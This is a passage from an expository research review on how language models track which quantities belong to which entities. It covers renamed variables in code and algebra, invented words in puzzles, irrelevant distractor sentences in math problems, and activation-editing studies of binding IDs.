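The way the gap closed fits the binding explanation less well. Between the simple and structured prompts, accuracy on the variants rose by 3.6 points, as it should if the list helped, but most of the change came from a 9-point fall in accuracy on the originals. The originals require just as much binding as the variants, so a list that made binding easier should have helped with both. The fall may be partly due to chance, since 9 points is only nine problems. The variant results are more reliable because they cover 5,000 answers,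 and on the variants the structured prompt did only about a point better than the two code prompts.

Memorisation could explain the fall on the original problems. If gemma-2b's training data included them, an unfamiliar answer format might have stopped the model from recalling the solutions. But the simple prompt also departs from the usual format, and the model did slightly better on the original problems with it than with the original prompt.

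The structured prompt also changes more than binding. It makes the model restate the question just before calculating, which could help it choose the right operations. It also makes the model write longer answers and copy every number into a list close to the calculation. The simple prompt isn't a neutral comparison either, because it removes the sentences that repeat who has what. When those sentences were removed, the gap grew from 7 to 10 points for gemma-2b, as fragile binding would predict, but shrank from 20 to 8 points for phi-2.

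Even if gemma-2b has a binding problem, these results do not connect it to unfamiliar names. Every variant could change names and numbers together, and the replacement names were common. Larger numbers do not seem to fully explain the drop with the simple prompt, which stayed significant after the adjustment for number size. The rest of the drop could come from the names, from some feature of the numbers that the measure does not capture, or from the model having seen the original problems before.

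The structured answers could have provided more direct evidence, because a reader could count the binding errors written in them, such as a "Given" list that gives Leah her sister's 42 chocolates. Długosz and colleagues instead sorted failures by form, such as an empty answer, an answer without a number or a wrong number.

One answer they print shows why the list itself is worth checking, because the model attached the values to the right groups and still failed. In the problem, a conference starts with 29 engineers and 15 artists, a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. So 11 people leave, two of them engineers and nine of them artists, and six artists remain. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct listed all three given numbers correctly and worked out that 11 people had left. It then subtracted the 27 engineers who stayed instead of the two who left, and got −1 artists.

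### The other failure profiles

Długosz and colleagues propose three other explanations, covering four models. Each cell gives accuracy on the originals and then on the variants, in percent.

| Model | Proposed cause | Original prompt | Simple | Structured | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | Limited arithmetic | 60.0, 39.7 | 45.0, 37.0 | 63.0, 46.0 | 63.0, 66.6 | 66.0, 63.8 |
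| gemma-2-9b | Learnt patterns | 69.0, 61.1 | 67.0, 61.5 | 72.0, 71.2 | 68.0, 65.8 | 68.0, 67.9 |
| Mathstral-7B | Learnt patterns | 82.0, 75.1 | 73.0, 68.7 | 78.0, 77.7 | 75.0, 78.9 | 78.0, 79.6 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | Dual-task interference | 55.0, 47.4 | 21.0, 16.6 | 16.0, 13.2 | 48.0, 55.1 | 49.0, 49.9 |

The case for limited arithmetic in phi-2 is the strongest of these. When the model wrote code and a computer did the calculating, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7 to 66.6 percent, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed. A successful remedy should produce this pattern, which gemma-2b's results with the structured prompt do not show. Code also makes a model write its bindings down, so this result alone could support either explanation. But phi-2 still had a gap of 17 points with the "Given" list, which suggests that binding is not the cause. Two other results complicate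 the arithmetic explanation. Adjusting for number size explained little of phi-2's drop, and the model left many questions unanswered with the original prompt.

For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop was significant only with the original prompt. The researchers conclude that these two models were reproducing patterns from their training data. For gemma-2-9b, that conclusion depends heavily on the significance threshold. Its gap was 7.9 points with the original prompt, 5.5 with the simple one and 0.8 with the structured one. If the 5.5-point gap had been significant, the model would have shown the same pattern as gemma-2b, and the researchers could have explained it the same way. It would arguably have been a better example than gemma-2b, because the structured prompt raised its accuracy on the variants by almost 10 points without lowering its accuracy on the original problems.

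Długosz and colleagues suggest that Meta-Llama-3-8B could not follow an unfamiliar answer format and solve the problem at the same time, which psychologists would call dual-task interference. The model gave many empty answers with both the simple and structured prompts. However, most of the decline had already appeared with the simple prompt, which asks for little formatting, and the model did much better with code. Some detail of the prompts' layout may have led it to stop early.

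The other three models, Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, are not profiled individually. In five of the eight models, including gemma and Mistral, the drop was no longer statistically significant in any of the four new formats. The researchers say extreme sensitivity to format could explain this.

Długosz and colleagues present all the profiles as hypotheses and note that the results might simply reflect how often each answer format appears in a model's training data. They say that establishing the causes would require looking inside the models with methods such as activation patching or circuit tracing, which maps the internal features that lead from a prompt to an answer.

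## Renaming variables in code, algebra and puzzles

Code is useful for testing renaming because anyone can run the renamed program and confirm that the output is the same. In the five-line program about Ana and Ben, `ben` could become a placeholder such as `var2`, a random string such as `xkqvzt`, an invented word such as `teblun`, or a misleading phrase such as `pens_lost`. These names could cause errors in a language model for different reasons.

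Renaming a variable may disrupt problem solving because the new name is unfamiliar and the model loses track of its value. Two of the rival explanations also apply here. The new name's usual meaning may interfere, as when a model subtracts because a variable is called `pens_lost`, or the renamed problem may no longer match one the model was trained on. Only an effect of unfamiliarity would support the hypothesis about variable binding.

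Which words change also matters. Renaming a variable or a person tests whether the model can attach a value to the new name, whereas replacing a word like "left" or "pick up" tests a different skill, learning what a new word means.

### Placeholders and look-alike names in code

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to predict the output of programs without running them. They selected fairly complex programs, 37 from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems. They then changed the names in the programs in four ways. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models.

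| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | `var1`, `method1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike strings | long runs of similar characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading names | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average, although a four-point drop on 37 programs is only one or two programs. Placeholder names like `var1` are common in code, so rarity is unlikely to explain the seven-point drop they caused on LiveCodeBench. Le, Pham and colleagues suspected memorisation, so they gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output and counted how often a model still answered with the old one. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading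 names. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, and placeholder names lowered its score there by only 0.7 points, compared with 7.4 for GPT-4o and 14.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. This would be expected if familiar names help some models recall a program they have seen before. Four models are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits models failing to recognize the program better than it fits them failing to bind variables.

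Look-alike strings hurt performance the most, and they lowered DeepSeek V3's LiveCodeBench score too, by 7.5 points. When two variables have nearly the same name, a model may well read the value of one for the other. That would be a true binding error, but it would be caused by the similarity of the names, much like the overlapping vectors for Ana and Ben in the toy example. This test therefore provides little evidence about names like Ovrik and Teblun, which are rare but easy to tell apart.

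### Garbled symbols in competition mathematics

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tested 18 models on algebraic renaming, replacing the letters in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They describe renaming as a test of "symbol-role binding", or whether a model keeps track of what each symbol stands for. In one problem about a buoy, the radius r became `radius` in a descriptive version, `monument` in a version with unrelated nouns, `perimeterlength` in a misleading version and `qzxwvtnp` in a garbled one.

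Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with descriptive names, 2.7 with unrelated nouns, 2.9 with misleading names and 3.2 with garbled strings. Garbled strings such as `qzxwvtnp` lowered accuracy by only half a point more than unrelated common words such as `monument`, so most of the loss must come from something the two kinds of name share. One possibility is that both remove a hint about what the variable stands for, such as `r` for a radius. Descriptive names keep the hint, which would explain why they lowered accuracy so little.

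Hao and colleagues also rewrote each problem so that its setting and answer changed but the plan of the proof stayed the same. This lowered accuracy by 10 points on average. Some of the rewritten problems were probably harder than the originals. But on the 537 that a language model judged equally difficult, accuracy still fell by 3.4 points, compared with at most 2.0 for any kind of renaming.

The share of problems that flipped from right to wrong is much larger than the drop in accuracy. Models failed 35.7 percent of the problems they had solved with the original letters when the variables were renamed to garbled strings. They failed 30.0 percent with descriptive names, even though those names barely changed overall accuracy, so almost as many problems must have gone from wrong to right. Each model had only one attempt at each version, and most of these flips probably reflect chance.

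In a follow-up, four models retried problems they had failed after renaming, this time with the opening of a correct solution in the prompt. An expert's opening helped, with models succeeding only with it in 90 cases and only without it in 28. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, rewritten with the new names, made no clear difference. This suggests that the models lacked a good approach to the problem, because if they had only lost track of what the symbols meant, their own opening should have helped too. However, an opening that stops at the first equation may not use many of the symbols.

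Two smaller tests give the hypothesis more support. On a sample of Putnam problems, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 58.8 to 47.1 percent with garbled strings, but only by 4.7 points with unrelated nouns. The drop with garbled strings is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.021), but it comes from 85 problems and is one of four renaming comparisons. On 159 problems from MATH, another collection of competition problems, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell 21.4 points with garbled strings, the largest drop among 12 comparisons. Garbled strings probably take more tokens than ordinary words, so the length of the names could also have contributed.

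### Invented words for objects and directions

One of the steepest falls in these studies comes from *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a test of spatial reasoning. Models read a short story that places objects on a grid, with sentences such as "XU is to the right and below XJX", and are then asked where one object lies relative to another. The number of steps in a problem is the number of sentences needed to solve it. With invented vocabulary, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 to 37 percent on one-step problems and from 60 to 14 percent on two-step problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, fell from 99 to 51 percent and from 83 to 38 percent.

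McPheat and colleagues replaced only the words for directions, so that XU was "to the absol voure of" XJX. The objects kept their labels, so the results are not evidence about unfamiliar names. The model had to infer the new vocabulary from five worked examples, each with a story written first in the invented words and then in English. A model could bind every position to the right object and still fail by getting the direction of "voure" wrong.

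The examples also seem to contain mistakes. In one story, "voure" means "to the right" in the second sentence and "directly below" (at the 6 o'clock position) in the fifth. "Picited" means "above" in one story and "north-east" in another. A careful human reader could not have built a consistent dictionary from this prompt, so the drop to 37 percent probably overstates how badly GPT-4o handles new words.

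McPheat and colleagues tested names separately, in an experiment much closer to the question. They kept the directions in English and named the objects with letter codes, English first names, British cities or invented words. They built the invented words from three-letter sequences in *Pride and Prejudice* and rejected any that were too close to a real English word. GPT-4o and o4-mini each did about equally well with every kind of name.

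That is good evidence against the hypothesis, at least for these two models. The problems require several steps, and the model has to avoid confusing one object's position with another's. Accuracy also had plenty of room to fall, since GPT-4o solved only 60 percent of two-step problems and 29 percent of five-step problems with letter codes. However, the worked examples used the same kind of names as the test problems, which may have made the unfamiliar names easier to handle. The objects in these stories also never move, whereas the number of Ben's pens changes.

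Invented words have also appeared in knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, replaced "knights" and "knaves" with "jabbas" and "tettes" and found no substantial difference in accuracy. However, a difference would have been hard to see because the models did so poorly. Without worked examples, the best of the six models solved about 30 percent of the three-character puzzles, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

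### Real words with the wrong meaning

A study needs to test unfamiliar and misleading names on the same problems to separate their effects. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) did this with 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript. One version of each function had short, uninformative names, and another had meaningful names that did not fit what the code did. Seven small models predicted the output under a range of prompts. Only two of them got more than a quarter of the answers right on the original code.

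| Names | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 45.0 | 40.5 |
| Uninformative | 64.2 | 44.0 | 38.7 |
| Misleading | 51.8 | 34.2 | 38.0 |

Meaningless names barely changed these two models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 10 to 12 points. Both models could evidently follow a value through a function as long as the variable's name did not suggest something false. The students' scores come from an earlier experiment with 50 computer science undergraduates.

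The pattern is less consistent within each language. With misleading names, the DeepSeek model lost about 20 points in JavaScript but only 5 in Python. SmolLM3-3B lost 7 points in Python with uninformative names and 8 with misleading ones. Each language had only ten functions, so one or two of them could produce differences like these. The larger models tested by Le, Pham and colleagues lost an average of only 3 to 4 points with misleading names, so the effect may be weaker in more capable models.

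A misleading word can do far more harm when the problem depends on its definition. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles and then altered the puzzles. Changes in wording, such as giving the characters uncommon names, generally disrupted fewer of the solved puzzles than changes in the logic. The exception was a version that swapped the roles so that knights always lied, on which accuracy was close to zero.

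Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. Training must have strengthened that association, since every puzzle in it had honest knights. The models therefore seem to have failed because "knight" was a familiar word.

### QwQ-32B and the renamed blocks

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) compares more kinds of name than any other study, and also examines the model's internals. It tests QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025 that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on block-stacking puzzles. In the standard puzzle, BlocksWorld, the solver rearranges blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The solver may hold only one block at a time and may not lift a block with another on top. QwQ-32B solved 96 percent of 300 puzzles with four blocks.

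The researchers then replaced the words for the actions and for the state of the blocks. In one version, "pick up" became "attack", and a block on top of another "craved" it. The blocks were still called Block A, Block B and so on, so this too tests new words for actions and relations, not new names for entities. The table gives some of the 20 versions.

| Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy (%) |
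|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |

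The results in this table suggest that unfamiliarity is not the main obstacle. Accuracy was highest with random strings. With invented words it was 29 percent, slightly above the 25 percent average for the 14 versions with real words in the main set.

Kharlapenko and colleagues think that words which belong together are harder to reinterpret. Planting, harvesting and pruning already have an order and a purpose, which the model has to ignore, while whispering and banishing have no such connection. The version with "release" for "pick up" and "grasp" for "put down" is an especially clear case, because each word means roughly the opposite of the action it names. Cooking terms fit this explanation less well, because they also form a coherent set, yet the model still solved 27 percent of those puzzles.

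The random strings gave good results for a different reason. QwQ-32B's reasoning identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld, translated the strings back into the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Successful solutions with other words typically took 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers conclude that some version of the renamed puzzle was probably in the model's training data. They found no such identification of the puzzle under any other naming.

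The drop from 96 percent to the scores in the table is harder to interpret than the differences between those scores. The standard prompt explains the rules in plain English, for example that a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The renamed prompt lists which facts must be true before each action and which become true or false afterwards. Part of the drop may therefore come from the change in format. Some may also come from the limit of about 24,600 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for a model whose successful answers take up to 20,000 tokens.

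### How the renamed words change inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tracked how the model represented a word like "attack" as it reasoned. At regular points, they averaged the model's activations over the word's recent occurrences and subtracted the average over all four actions. The resulting vector represented what set that action apart from the others. They repeated this for every naming except the random strings, and measured how similar in direction the vectors for the same action were across namings.

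The vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" had little in common at first, although both words stood for picking up a block. Their similarity grew as the reasoning went on and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model usually stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. Meanwhile, the vectors for different actions moved apart. The model was apparently replacing each word's ordinary meaning with its role in the puzzle. Its base model, which lacked the extra training in reasoning, showed nearly the same change when it read the same text.

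To test whether this change helps the model solve puzzles, the researchers took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the activations for the same actions early in new attempts, using two parts original activation to one part added vector. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.4 to 1.8 points at the layers where the effect was statistically significant. Vectors averaged over all the namings worked at least as well as those from the naming in use, so the benefit did not depend on particular words. The evidence is modest because the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05 and came from tests at several layers.

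Adding random noise to the early layers also improved accuracy. Noise contains no information about the puzzle, so it most likely helped by blurring the words' usual meanings, which made the new ones easier for the model to learn. Noise no longer helped at layer 20, where vectors for the different actions were beginning to separate. Both results fit interference from familiar meanings, and neither would be expected if the model struggled because it had never seen the words before.

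## Adding irrelevant people, quantities and clauses

If the hypothesis is right, added distractors should also cause a model to attach quantities to the wrong owner. Many studies have found that irrelevant text lowers accuracy, but only some of the ways it can do so involve binding. Adding any of these three sentences to the problem about Ana and Ben would leave its answer at 16.

| Added sentence | What it makes harder | Possible wrong answer |
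|---|---|---|
| "Carl has 7 pens." | Keeping each number with its owner | 20, if Carl's 7 replaces Ben's 5 |
| "Two of Ben's pens are blue." | Judging which facts matter | 14, if the model subtracts the 2 |
| "The kitchen window faces the garden." | Finding the relevant text in a longer problem | None in particular |

Carl owns a quantity of the same type as Ben's, so a model could confuse their numbers. The blue pens are Ben's, and a model can bind the 2 correctly but still subtract it when it shouldn't. The window is filler that only adds length. If distractors cause errors by disrupting binding, adding other owners like Carl should be especially harmful, and the wrong answers should show numbers assigned to the wrong owners.

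### GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first large test, GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the altered ones when it wrote out its steps. The drop is probably a little inflated, because the test uses only problems that at least one of the paper's prompting methods had solved.

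The added sentences also varied in topic and in whom they mentioned. Accuracy was 63.1 percent when the sentence was close to the problem's topic and 80.7 percent when it was about something else, such as a shoe size. It was 68.3 percent when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", and 76.6 percent when it used a separate name, such as Ada. Confusion about whom a quantity belongs to could explain the second gap, since "Jeanne's neighbor" contains Jeanne's name. But with the newer text-davinci-003, that gap disappeared (68.7 against 68.1 percent), while topic still made a difference of almost 10 points. A new name was, if anything, less harmful than one repeated from the problem.

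Simple changes fixed some of the failures. Telling code-davinci-002 to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4 to 77.8 percent, which suggests that it had failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information in some problems. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised the score to 88.1 percent, so the model could often solve a problem that it had failed on a single attempt.

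GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues built from their GSM-Symbolic templates, adds to each problem a clause that looks relevant to the calculation but calls for no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

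Phi-3-mini scored 83.7 percent on GSM8K, 80.7 on GSM-Symbolic and only 18.0 on GSM-NoOp. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 percent on GSM-Symbolic to 63.1 on GSM-NoOp, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7 to 77.4. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, helped some a lot and others hardly at all.

Binding errors do not seem to cause the failures that Mirzadeh and colleagues present as examples. The models correctly treated the small kiwis as Oliver's. In another problem, Liam is buying school supplies, and the text mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. O1-preview used the right prices and percentage, but it took 10 percent off today's prices, which the problem did not call for. In a third problem, the question is how much more the sourdough loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and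 2 muffins". Both o1 models left out the donated items. The official answer counts them, but a person could easily read the question as excluding them.

### Length, numbers and meaning

A NoOp clause makes a problem longer, adds a number and suggests an operation. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original GSM-NoOp data is not public, so they wrote new NoOp clauses with the help of a language model. They also wrote two kinds of filler of matching length. One used the same numbers as the NoOp clause in a harmless description, and the other had no numbers. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step.

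| Model | Filler without numbers | Filler with the same numbers | NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

One clause's worth of extra length did almost nothing, and an extra number did some harm. Most of the loss came from what the clause seemed to ask for. That points to planning more than to binding, in line with Qu and Gomes's evidence from inside the models that NoOp clauses corrupt the choice of operations. (How much harm a NoOp clause does depends heavily on the test. Gemma-2-9B scored 55.6 percent with the new clauses and 22.3 percent in the original study, which also used a different prompt.)

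*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested larger amounts of irrelevant text by inserting between one and 2N irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems, where N is the number of sentences in the original. At the highest level, two-thirds of the sentences are irrelevant. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 13 models tested.

| Model | Original | One sentence, with numbers | 2N sentences, with numbers | One sentence, no numbers | 2N sentences, no numbers |
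|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 94.0 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0 | 61.6 | 48.3 | 68.8 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 63.5 | 47.5 | 12.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 |

Added sentences that contained numbers did far more harm than those that didn't, in every model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 27 points with the first kind and 4 with the second. The numbers may not fully explain this gap, because the two kinds of sentence also came from different sources. Those without numbers were general facts on subjects such as physics and history, written with help from GPT-4. Those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, so they also brought in people, purchases and events that could pass for part of the story.

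Those borrowed sentences often contain pronouns, which can change what the problem means. "He runs 60 meters each sprint" was about James in its original problem, but in a story about Josh it becomes a fact about Josh. An inserted name can also change who a later pronoun refers to. In another problem, Rosie runs 10 miles per hour for 3 hours. The inserted sentence, "Jennie is helping at her mom's office", comes next, followed by "After that, she runs 5 miles per hour" and a question about how far "she" can run in 7 hours. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 35 miles, for Jennie, instead of 50 for Rosie. It gave Rosie's speed to Jennie, which is a natural way to read the text after the insertion.

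### Many rival owners

Unlike those two studies, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on rivals like Carl. It uses a set of generated problems called GSM-DC. Each problem is a network of quantities, a few of which form the path to the answer. The rest are distractors of the same type. For example, a problem may ask about the Zion Markets in a science park while also giving the number of Zion Markets on an engineering campus.

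At five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. A solution earned credit only if every written step was correct. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so a model could lose credit for a faulty or unnecessary step and still get the answer right. The problems are also unusual because all arithmetic is modulo 5, so 4 × 4 equals 1.

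Yang, Huang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They fit the error rate to a power of the number of distractors, and for Grok-3-Beta the exponent rises from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. However, the 0.49 does not match the scores. The error rate rises from 57 to 81 percent as the number of distractors goes from one to fifteen, which gives an exponent of about 0.13.

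GSM-DC is useful here because its scoring helps separate errors in choosing quantities from errors in calculation. A program checks every step, and a separate path check tests whether the model used all the quantities it needed and no others, regardless of how it calculated with them. A solution that passes the path check but fails the step check contains a calculation error. After training on problems without distractors, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, was tested on problems with them. It got every step right in 35.9 percent of cases and passed the path check in 41.3 percent. It therefore used the wrong set of quantities in 58.7 percent of the problems, while calculation errors alone account for only 5.4 percent.

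Training on problems with distractors helped the same small model. After training on clean problems, it solved 82.0 percent of new clean problems and 35.9 percent of those with distractors. After training on problems with many distractors, it solved 82.3 percent of the clean problems and 78.0 percent of those with distractors. On problems with more steps than it had seen in training, its score with distractors was still only 18.6 percent. Its difficulty with rival quantities therefore came partly from its training data, at least for problems of familiar length. These results do not show whether the model originally failed to tell owners apart or failed to ignore quantities that it had bound correctly. There is also no comparison with neutral filler, so the effect of fifteen extra sentences cannot be separated from the effect of fifteen rival quantities.

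### Distraction in newer models

Adding a few irrelevant sentences to grade-school problems now reduces strong models' accuracy only slightly. o3 lost only 3.5 points even with 2N numerical sentences added, and Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point with one distractor in MGSM-Pro.

The results differ for harder problems. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Accuracy fell from 66.5 to 55.1 percent for models that reason by default and from 44.3 to 30.4 percent for models with no reasoning mode. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, which is fair if the drops are measured in percentage points.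 But relative to their accuracy without the passage, the reasoning models lost 17 percent and the others 31 percent.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the harm from the passage. With the passage, the models' written reasoning matched the reference solution 45.9 percent of the time, down from 57.9, but their final answers followed from that reasoning about as often as before, so the added errors were in the reasoning itself. A model may have assigned a number to the wrong firm or solved for the wrong thing, and the grading does not distinguish between these errors. The experiment also did not include a neutral passage of the same length.

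Longer reasoning may also give a model more chances to bring in irrelevant details. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images with versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned irrelevant details more often, including in their wrong answers. It is unclear whether the same holds for arithmetic stories.

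### What the wrong answers reveal

Adding Carl's pens to the total (which gives 23) is a planning error, and using his number of pens as Ben's (which gives 20) is a binding error. Both lower accuracy equally, so the only way to tell which one a model made is to look at its wrong answer.

Researchers have only partly examined how models misuse irrelevant numbers. Shi and colleagues list using the irrelevant number as a common error, but they do not report how often it happened or what the number was used for. Qu and Gomes found 720 failures in which Llama-3.3-70B used a number that appeared only in the NoOp clause. The model's accuracy implies about 1,100 failures in total, so most of them probably followed this pattern. Qu and Gomes do not report whether the model used the number as an extra term in the calculation or in place of another number. GSM-DC's path check fails a solution in both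 cases, so a failed check does not show which error occurred.

The nine wrong answers that Sun and colleagues print in their appendix are a useful warning against assuming that the distractor's number is to blame. Only two of them use it:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked out the correct cost of some pastries, $694, and then added the $90 cost of planting a tree.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B multiplied the fibre in a robe by a teacher's two lessons a day, and then by ten teachers whom the problem never mentions.

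The answer about Jennie is a third example. The other six answers don't use the distractor's number. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for instance, treated a computer restart as irrelevant along with the inserted sentence about traffic, although the restart was part of the original problem. O3 counted 12 years from age 23 to 34 instead of 11, an error it might have made without the distractor.

The clearest case of one number replacing another comes from GSM-IC. Maria uses a bar of soap every 2 months, each bar costs $8, and her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. Maria will therefore spend $48 on soap in a year. With a prompt that splits problems into smaller questions, code-davinci-002 wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months, which is the neighbour's number. That mistake alone would have given $8 × 12/10, or $9.60, but the model answered $960 because it had also planned to multiply by the 10 months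 instead of dividing. With two other prompts, the model never used the 10 but still answered wrongly. It answered $96 with one prompt because it ignored how long a bar lasts, and $192 with the other because it multiplied by the 2 months instead of dividing.

So evaluators have to either read the working behind a wrong answer or choose numbers that make each mistake give a different answer. With Carl added, two mistakes in the problem about Ana and Ben give the same answer. A model that starts Ben with Ana's 12 pens answers 30, and so does a model that adds Carl's 7 pens to Ben's 5 at the start, because 7 + 5 is also 12. If Carl had 11 pens, adding them at the start would give 38, adding them at the end would give 27, and using them in place of Ben's would give 28. Of these mistakes, only starting Ben with Ana's pens would then give 30.

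## How models match an entity to its attribute

We can sometimes tell from a wrong answer that a model used Ana's number for Ben, but not how models usually keep the two apart. To study that, researchers edit a model's activations and see which edits change its answers. They mostly do this with short lists of facts that involve no arithmetic, such as who lives in which country.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a language model gives each entity and its attribute a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. In their passage about where Alice and Bob live, Alice and France would both get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand would both get tag 1. When the question asks about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same tag as Bob.

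The tags are vectors, and the model attaches them by addition:

```
Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)
```

Γ_E(e, k) is the activation at the position of entity e when it has tag k, and Γ_A(a, k) is the corresponding activation for attribute a. In each line, the first term depends only on the word and the second only on the tag. Tags like these solve the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about unordered sets of features. If Ana and 12 have tag 0 while Ben and 5 have tag 1, swapping the numbers produces a different set.

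Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, with two people and two countries. They began with two predictions.

The first is factorizability, which means that the activation at a country's position contains only the country and its tag, or at least nothing else that affects the answer. They tested this by running the model on a second passage about other people and countries, then copying the activation of its first country over that of the first country in the original passage. If Italy replaces France, the model should answer that Alice lives in Rome, and its answer about Bob should stay the same. The results matched this prediction. When they also replaced Alice's activation, the model matched the new name to the new country, and it gave all the options roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

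The second prediction is position independence. The models in this study apply information about token position separately at every layer, so the researchers could swap the apparent positions of Alice's and Bob's activations without changing the activations themselves. The answers hardly changed, whereas a model that matched people to countries by position would have swapped them. Moving a country later in the text did make the model somewhat more likely to choose it, whoever it belonged to, and the researchers corrected for this bias in their accuracy scores.

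### Swapping the tags

A more direct test is to change the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by subtracting the average activation of the first country from that of the second, over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the effects of the particular countries used. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. They did the same for the people.

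| Tags swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model consistently match each person with the other person's country. Its accuracy was near 0, whereas guessing between the two countries would have given about 0.5. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, with accuracy staying at 0.97 or higher.

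The same averaged vectors worked for every name tested. This is good evidence that the tags do not depend on the name they are attached to, at least among these names.

The tags do not depend much on the subject of the text either. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags in a version with three people, accuracy fell to about chance (0.33). It rose to 0.88 when they put back tags estimated from the same task, to 0.80 with tags from a task about people's favourite foods, and to 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes. This is some evidence against the part of the hypothesis about unfamiliar phrasing, although all these tasks use short, simple sentences.

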